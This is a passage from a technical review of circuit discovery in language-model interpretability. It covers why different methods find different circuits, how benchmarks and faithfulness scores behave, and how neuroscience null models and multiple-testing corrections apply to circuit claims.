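The two circuits shared 96 edges, or 4.1 per cent of the edges in either. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46. On eight other sets of prompts, mostly about grammar, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5 to 11 per cent, and every circuit was more than 91 per cent accurate.

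Other discovery methods also gave varying results. ACDC found different circuits when the researchers changed the order in which it tested the heads within each layer. EAP found different circuits when the researchers replaced the names in the prompts, which should not affect how the task works.

Edge Pruning gave more consistent results when its criterion was stricter. The two least similar circuits for indirect object identification overlapped by 34 per cent when the method had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token, but by 6 per cent when it only had to get the task right. Some of the variety therefore comes from accepting any circuit that ranks two names correctly. If the full model gave the correct name a lead of 4 over the other name, a circuit that gave it a lead of 0.1 would still score 100 per cent.

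Chen and colleagues attribute the variety to the way contributions add up in the residual stream. Suppose four edges add 3, 2, 2 and 1 to the correct name's lead. The 3 and the 1 together give a lead of 4, and so do the two 2s, although the pairs share no edges. With thousands of edges, the number of such combinations is enormous. Their proof that circuits with little overlap exist relies on this idea. The proof assumes that the effects of edges add up and leaves out the model's normalisation layers, so it applies only approximately to a real transformer.

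### Rival explanations or one mechanism?

Chen and colleagues conclude that each circuit is one of many valid ways for the model to do the task. They distinguish this from self-repair, where backup heads matter only after an ablation, because they believe their alternative circuits are all active during normal operation. If they are right, a single published circuit is one of several competing mechanisms.

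The paper's own results give some reason to doubt that circuit B is an independent mechanism. Circuits A and B share 96 edges, so removing A leaves the rest of B in place. If B were independent, the model should still do well, but its accuracy drops to 46 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial or the thousands of other edges left in the model interfere with B.

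There is good evidence that some shared edges are important. Chen and colleagues extracted 20 circuits for the task. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, 11 appeared in all 20. Each circuit contained only about 3 per cent of the model's edges, so 20 random circuits of that size would almost certainly share none. The 11 shared edges were also more than 90 per cent accurate by themselves.

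The researchers reduced this core to three edges, which were 86.7 per cent accurate. They run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the value input of one attention head, and from that head to the output. Removing any one of them from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8 per cent or more, while removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent. This is puzzling because the edges form a single path, so removing one should already break it.

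The three-edge circuit may work by a shortcut. Kevin Wang and colleagues identified its attention head (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero) as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of names it attends to. With nothing reaching its query and key inputs, the head attends equally to all tokens. The wrong name appears twice in the prompt and the right name once, so the head would lower the wrong name's score more. If so, the circuit gets the answer by a crude form of counting. In the full model, the head can attend to some tokens more than others, so the circuit's success would not show that the model normally solves the task this way.

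Chen and colleagues argue that the three edges are not an essential core. Removing all three from the circuits they had already found cut average accuracy to 52.3 per cent. When they barred DiscoGP from using these edges, it found no circuit for the whole task that was more than 80 per cent accurate. But it did find circuits above that threshold when they separated prompts like "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" from prompts with the opening names in the opposite order. The core therefore seemed essential only because one circuit had to handle both word orders.

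This fits another explanation for some of the variety, that a single task can combine several real mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* groups prompts before extracting circuits, then tests each circuit on the other variants of the task. In one Llama-3.1-8B example, a circuit found mainly for three-number problems also handled two-number problems, but the two-number circuit did not handle three-number problems. In other cases, each circuit worked only on its own variant, or every circuit worked on all of them. It is reasonable to interpret circuits as rival mechanisms when they fail to transfer in either direction, but not when they all transfer.

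By this standard, the copying circuits look like variants of one mechanism. Some heads record which token came before each position, and later "induction" heads use this record to find the earlier match and copy what followed it. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that both kinds of head were concentrated among the components shared by all five sets of prompts. Yet in the largest model, the edges common to every set recovered only 14 per cent of the circuits' accuracy. Groups of heads therefore play the same roles across the prompt sets, even though the exact edges vary.

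They caution that their results do not show whether the model itself has several independent pathways or whether ACDC selects different parts of one redundant pathway. Settling this would require removing several of the circuits, one at a time and in combination.

Describing circuits by their edges can make one mechanism look like many. Describing them by whole components would remove some of this variation, but it can also hide real differences between mechanisms. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares whole-component circuits for six tasks. In Gemma-2 models, circuits selected with EAP-IG overlapped by 62 to 100 per cent for any two tasks, and those for Boolean logic and indirect object identification were identical. At that level, a circuit cannot explain what distinguishes one task from another.

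How much this matters depends on what the circuit is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation that lets people predict or control a system may be useful even if it isn't the only one. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use both. Similarly, a researcher who wants to predict a model's answers could use any circuit that predicts them well on new prompts. But someone who wants to remove a behaviour needs to know about every route that can produce it.

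### Scoring against one planted circuit

Chen and colleagues criticise benchmarks based on Tracr and InterpBench for assuming there is only one correct circuit. As a result, an algorithm that returns an equally good alternative to the planted circuit scores lower for every edge that differs.

The criticism is less damaging to these benchmarks than to tests that use the published circuit in GPT-2 small. An alternative circuit cannot run through the idle layers of a Tracr model. InterpBench's strictness loss discourages routes through components outside the planted circuit, so reporting one of those components is usually a real mistake. GPT-2 small had no such training, so an unexpected edge there could belong to an equally good circuit.

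Planted circuits are still not completely unique. InterpBench guards against components outside the planted circuit affecting the answer, but only under patching with activations from other prompts. Some of these components affect the answer when zeros replace their output, so a method that uses zeros, like DiscoGP, could find a different circuit. Edges missing from the circuit a method finds are also ambiguous, because part of the planted circuit may be enough to reproduce the behaviour under the chosen ablation.

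Tests of brain connectivity methods have a similar problem when the data cannot determine the direction of a connection. If the true network is X → Y → Z and a method uses only conditional independence, a fair test would also accept the reverse chain (Z → Y → X) and the fork (X ← Y → Z). In very small models, designers of circuit benchmarks could likewise list every circuit that passes the chosen criteria and give credit for any of them. In larger models, where listing them all quickly becomes impossible, they could run the same interventions on the reported circuit and the planted one, and count a missing edge as an error only if the results differ.

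A benchmark could also plant two routes to the same answer and check whether a method finds both. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained two-rule models that come close to this, but each rule gives a different answer, and the researchers knew only which groups of components each rule used, not the exact edges. InterpBench tests whether a method can recover a circuit after training has suppressed most of the alternatives, so a good score there is weak evidence that the method would find every important route in a language model.

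## Scores, thresholds and comparisons with chance

A method can score highly without recovering the correct circuit, even in a network that has only one. Most candidate edges are false, so a method that rarely accepts a false edge can still return more false edges than true ones.

### A high AUROC with mostly false edges

Suppose a computation graph has 1,000 candidate edges, of which 20 are true. A method finds 90 per cent of the true edges and wrongly accepts 10 per cent of the other 980. The resulting circuit has 18 true edges and 98 false ones, so the method's precision is 18/116, or about 16 per cent.

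The same method could have an edge AUROC of about 0.96, assuming that the scores of true and false edges follow bell curves of equal width. AUROC compares one true edge with one false edge at a time, so unlike precision, it does not depend on how rare the true edges are. If 200 of the 1,000 edges were true, the same error rates would give 180 true edges and 80 false ones. Precision would then be 69 per cent, while AUROC would be unchanged.

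A stricter threshold improves precision but loses true edges. With the same bell curves and 20 true edges, the choices include:

| Share of false edges accepted | True edges returned | False edges returned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 1% | 12 | 10 | 55% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 1 | 86% |

All three circuits come from the same ranking, which has a single AUROC. A researcher can see which threshold works best on a planted circuit, but has to choose one for an ordinary language model without knowing the true circuit.

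NetSim's c-sensitivity has a weakness similar to AUROC's, because it does not penalise the highest-scoring 5 per cent of false connections, which would be 49 edges in this example. Average precision, which Tan and colleagues report alongside AUROC, is more sensitive to such errors. It is the mean of the precision values at the ranks of the true edges. If the only two true edges rank first and fourth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average is 0.75.

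### Scoring methods when nobody knows the circuit

None of these measures works without a ground truth. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, therefore score methods by how well their circuits preserve a model's behaviour. The benchmark uses four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and four tasks: indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. It defines faithfulness as

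*f* = [*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)] / [*m*(model) − *m*(nothing)]

*m* is the correct answer's lead over the answer to the corrupted prompt, and *m*(nothing) is that lead when corrupted activations replace all the original ones. If the lead is 4 for the full model, −2 with nothing kept, and 1 for the circuit, then *f* = (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6 = 0.5.

Mueller and colleagues avoid depending on one threshold by measuring *f* for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's edges to all of them. They plot *f* against size and calculate two areas. The area under the curve, called CPR, is higher for circuits that do the task well, including those that outperform the full model. The area between the curve and 1, called CMD, increases when a circuit does better or worse than the full model, so lower is better. A circuit with an *f* of 1.5 therefore improves CPR but worsens CMD.

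The benchmark also includes one model with a planted circuit for indirect object identification. The table compares edge AUROC on that model with CMD on two ordinary ones:

| Method | AUROC, planted circuit | CMD, GPT-2 small, names | CMD, Qwen-2.5, names | CMD, Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending prompts | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
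| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Mask learning | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Patching every edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Across all models and tasks, the version of EAP-IG that blends prompts did best on average. Patching every edge measures each edge's effect exactly, but it did surprisingly poorly outside GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran the method on too few examples because it is slow, and that the edges' separate effects may not predict the effect of removing many edges at once.

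The two kinds of score can rank methods differently. Information flow routes, a method that looks for similar vectors without intervening on the model, matched the leading EAP-IG variant on the planted circuit but had a far worse CMD. This comparison used only one planted model, so it doesn't show how often the rankings differ.

CMD also depends mostly on large circuits, because its horizontal axis is the share of edges and circuits with less than 10 per cent of the edges cover only a tenth of it. If a method's circuits recovered nothing up to 1 per cent of the edges and everything from 2 per cent, its CMD would be about 0.014, as good as the best result in the table. But 1 per cent of GPT-2 small's edges is about 320, nearly five times as many as ACDC kept for completing a war's end date. A low CMD is therefore weak evidence about the small circuits that researchers usually try to interpret.

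CMD and CPR also cannot identify which edges are right. Two circuits that share few edges get the same score if they preserve the behaviour equally well. The scores depend, too, on the choice of corrupted prompts, which Mueller and colleagues fix for every example to keep comparisons between methods fair.

### Null models in neuroscience

The random scores in the last row of the table are a null model, a comparison in which the effect of interest is absent. Neuroscientists use several kinds of null model, each to test a different claim.

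Shuffling subjects, as in NetSim, tests whether two regions are connected at all. It pairs region 1's signal from one person with region 2's signal from another. If many such pairs correlate at 0.3, a correlation of 0.3 within one person is poor evidence of a connection.

*Evidence for increased parallel information transmission in human brain networks* instead shuffled the signals among the regions of each brain, 3,000 times per subject, but kept the anatomical connections in place. The signals remained correlated with one another but no longer matched the anatomy, so this tests whether the relationship between activity and anatomy matters.

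Claims about a network's overall shape need a different null model, because a region with many connections will lie on many short routes however the rest of the brain is wired. *Influence of Wiring Cost on the Large-Scale Architecture of Human Cortical Connectivity* describes the usual remedy: pick two connections at random, say A–B and C–D, and swap their ends to make A–C and B–D. Repeating this many times scrambles the network but preserves each region's number of connections, or degree. Fukushima and Leibnitz, in *Effects of packetization on communication dynamics in brain networks*, used a directed version that preserves the numbers of incoming and outgoing connections separately.

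The analyst then computes the same measure on the real and rewired networks. *Resolving inter-regional communication capacity in the human connectome* uses 100 rewired networks and expresses each real value as the number of standard deviations from the rewired networks' average. If a measure is 12 in the brain and averages 10 in the rewired networks, with a standard deviation of 1, the brain's value is two standard deviations higher than expected from the regions' degrees.

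### The dead salmon

An analyst who runs thousands of tests can get false positives even with a suitable null model. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They tested 8,064 voxels for a difference between the photographs and rest, using a threshold of *p* < 0.001. Sixteen voxels passed, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

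With 8,064 tests at that threshold, chance alone should produce about eight positives. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxels remained, even at much more lenient thresholds. *Go Figure* notes that the point of the salmon study was that a standard correction removes the problem, though people often cite it as proof that fMRI is unreliable. According to Bennett and colleagues, about a quarter of the relevant articles in *NeuroImage* in 2008 reported no such correction.

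The strictest common correction, Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. It limits the chance of even one false positive, but misses many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the results instead. It sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

*k*th smallest *p*-value ≤ *kq*/*m*

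It then accepts the results with the *k* smallest *p*-values. With 1,000 tests and *q* set at 5 per cent, it accepts at least ten results if the tenth-smallest *p*-value is 0.0005 or less.

Network inference needs corrections for multiple testing because the number of possible connections grows quickly with the number of neurons. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) gives the example of 80 neurons, which have 6,320 possible directed connections. Testing each at the 5 per cent level would produce about 316 false connections if none were real.

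Circuit researchers sometimes apply the same corrections. In their study of copying circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran 160 tests of how the circuits functioned. After correction, 38 remained significant, including all six comparisons with random baselines.

Correcting for multiple comparisons does not help if the null model is too easy to beat. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that 47 per cent of the possible couplings between pairs of heads in GPT-2 are significantly stronger than a theoretical null predicts. Drawing an edge for each would connect nearly half of all pairs, so the paper compares each pair with others of the same type, separated by the same number of layers, and then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The resulting edges are unusually strong for their kind, which is a more useful standard than being stronger than chance, but this doesn't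 establish that they matter to any particular behaviour.

### Explanations of models that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea behind the dead salmon study to neural networks. The experiment used BERT, a language model, with random weights, so the model had learned nothing about language. Some of its activations still correlated with whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted the sentiment better than chance.

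The correlations have the same cause as the active voxels in the salmon, and correcting for multiple tests should remove them. The classifier, however, succeeds because random layers still pass on some information about which words are in the sentence, so it can learn that "terrible" indicates negative sentiment. Its predictions are better than chance, but they are not evidence that the model computes sentiment.

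The proposed test is to run the whole analysis on the trained model and on copies with random weights, then check whether the trained model's result is clearly stronger. A partly trained copy would instead test whether the result depends on the later stages of training. Such comparisons are easy to run on a transformer but impossible on a brain. They matter for circuits too, because work cited in the paper found circuits, and even causal explanations, in random networks.

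### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

A researcher can also keep the trained model and replace the circuit with a random one. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, built random circuits by adding random paths from input to output until each circuit reached a chosen size.

The published circuits for indirect object identification and for completing a war's end date were both more faithful than at least 90 per cent of random circuits, even when those circuits contained 90 per cent of the model's edges. This is less impressive than it sounds, because if a behaviour needs 20 particular edges, a random selection of 90 per cent of the edges will include all 20 only about 12 per cent of the time. Beating random circuits rules out luck, but the circuit may still be incomplete or contain many unnecessary edges.

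Shi and colleagues also devised three stricter tests of what an ideal circuit should do:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the prompts. The test allows anything from 40 to 60 per cent.
- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the rest of the model's performance should have no relationship to the full model's.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers had added to it.

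| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (copying a repeated pattern) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| War's end date | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits passed every test, which is good evidence that the tests are achievable. The induction and docstring circuits come from very small transformers. Neither of the two circuits from GPT-2 small passed any test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the edges from one of these, the indirect object circuit, and about half from the other, with little effect on faithfulness.

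Failing the equivalence test can exaggerate a circuit's faults. The test counts how often the circuit outscores the model, not by how much, so a circuit that always scored slightly lower would fail. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the researchers found no significant difference or relationship. They did not measure how often a flawed circuit would pass.

Measuring the damage from removing a circuit proved less reliable. For both GPT-2 small circuits, replacing the whole model's activations with those from corrupted prompts did less damage than replacing only the circuit's activations. This odd result disappeared when zeros replaced the activations, so here too the conclusion depends on the choice of ablation.

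### How much a circuit changes when the analysis is repeated

A circuit can outperform every random circuit and still depend on the particular prompts in the dataset. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested for this dependence with the bootstrap. They created 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original at random, allowing repeats, and ran EAP-IG on each. They measured the overlap between the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

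Across three language models and three tasks, the average overlap between circuits found from bootstrap samples of the prompts was 0.56. Two circuits of 100 edges with that overlap would share about 72. Overlap was 0.79 when the researchers generated new prompts and 0.80 when they paraphrased prompts, though the paraphrasing figure leaves out one of the tasks. Bootstrapping may have changed the circuits more than new prompts did because a bootstrap sample contains only about 63 per cent of the original prompts, with the rest repeats.

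Some of this instability comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues patched edges exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average. For EAP's estimates, it was often larger than the average. Averaging over 100 independent prompts would reduce the error to about 5 per cent of the average effect for exact patching and about 10 per cent for EAP. Errors of this size would still allow the strongest edges to be identified, but they could easily change which edges fall just above the threshold.

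Changing the settings had larger effects. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two EAP-IG circuits for completing a war's end date had 10 and 28 edges and shared only three. The two runs differed in how they combined scores across prompts and in which replacement activations they used. Each circuit agreed with the full model on about 80 per cent of prompts, so neither was preferable on faithfulness. The most extreme result for indirect object identification was a pair of circuits with six and nine edges that shared only one. This result is less informative because both circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69 per cent of prompts, so neither explained the model's behaviour well.

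Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is at least 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. They note that their measure counts every edge equally and may hide a stable core. Stability also doesn't guarantee accuracy. In NetSim, for example, regions that contained each other's signals would produce the same false connections in every scan.

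### A shared circuit that depended on a tie-break

An overlap score also needs a null model. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared circuits from a dense model with circuits from one in which 75 per cent of the weights were zero. The two models looked alike when judged by the ten most-connected attention heads in each circuit, with an average overlap of 0.67.

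But many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties in numerical order. Suppose each of two models has three heads that score highest, all different from the other model's three, followed by the same 200 heads tied for fourth place. Numerical order fills the other seven places in both top-ten lists with the same heads, so the overlap is 7/13, or 0.54, even though the three highest-scoring heads are all different. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell from 0.67 to 0.03, with no change to the circuits or scores.

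The overlap between groups of connections was 0.16, about the same as a random baseline. When Sheng and Fu extracted a circuit twice from the same model, the groups of connections overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but random selections of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77 in the sparse model. A fixed threshold of 0.8 could therefore be hard to reach in one study and close to chance in another.

Some conclusions were more robust. Sheng and Fu ranked models with different training histories by circuit size, and the ranking stayed the same whether they treated a head's query and key as one node or two. They recommend that researchers report the graph type, extraction rule and threshold, tie-breaking method, random baseline, and whether they compared heads or connections.

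### Applying the reporting rules to a published circuit

The 2026 workshop proposal *A Path Already Walked* calls such a set of declarations a "graph contract". The contract should name the nodes, edges, prompts and null model, as well as the behaviour the graph is supposed to predict. Measuring an edge involves further choices, such as whether to keep positive and negative effects separate and where to set the threshold.

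The null model has to suit a transformer. Degree-preserving rewiring could swap the targets of two edges, one from layer 1 to layer 3 and the other from layer 9 to layer 11, producing an impossible edge from layer 9 back to layer 3. The proposal therefore requires nulls that preserve layer order as well as density and degrees. It also recommends finding a pattern on one set of data and testing it on another, because so many free choices make it easy to find a pattern by chance.

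The circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues published for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small meets part of this standard:

| Declaration | Published claim |
|---|---|
| Nodes | 26 attention heads, with roles at particular token positions |
| Edges | Effects between heads, found largely by patching, but the faithfulness test replaced whole heads |
| Prompts | Template sentences with two names, compared with prompts that use other names |
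| Behaviour | The correct name's lead over the wrong one |
| Null model | None for the faithfulness score |

These details narrow the claim. On sentences built from these templates, the 26 heads preserve 87 per cent of the correct name's lead when averages replace the outputs of the other heads. The claim does not cover ordinary text or the edges between the heads, which the test did not isolate.

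The random circuits of Shi and colleagues only partly provide the missing null comparison, because they consist of edges rather than heads and use activations from corrupted prompts instead of averages. A closer comparison would test random sets of 26 heads, with the same number in each layer as the published circuit, on the same prompts and with the same averages. If many of those sets also preserved most of the lead, the 87 per cent would be weak evidence for the particular heads in the published circuit.
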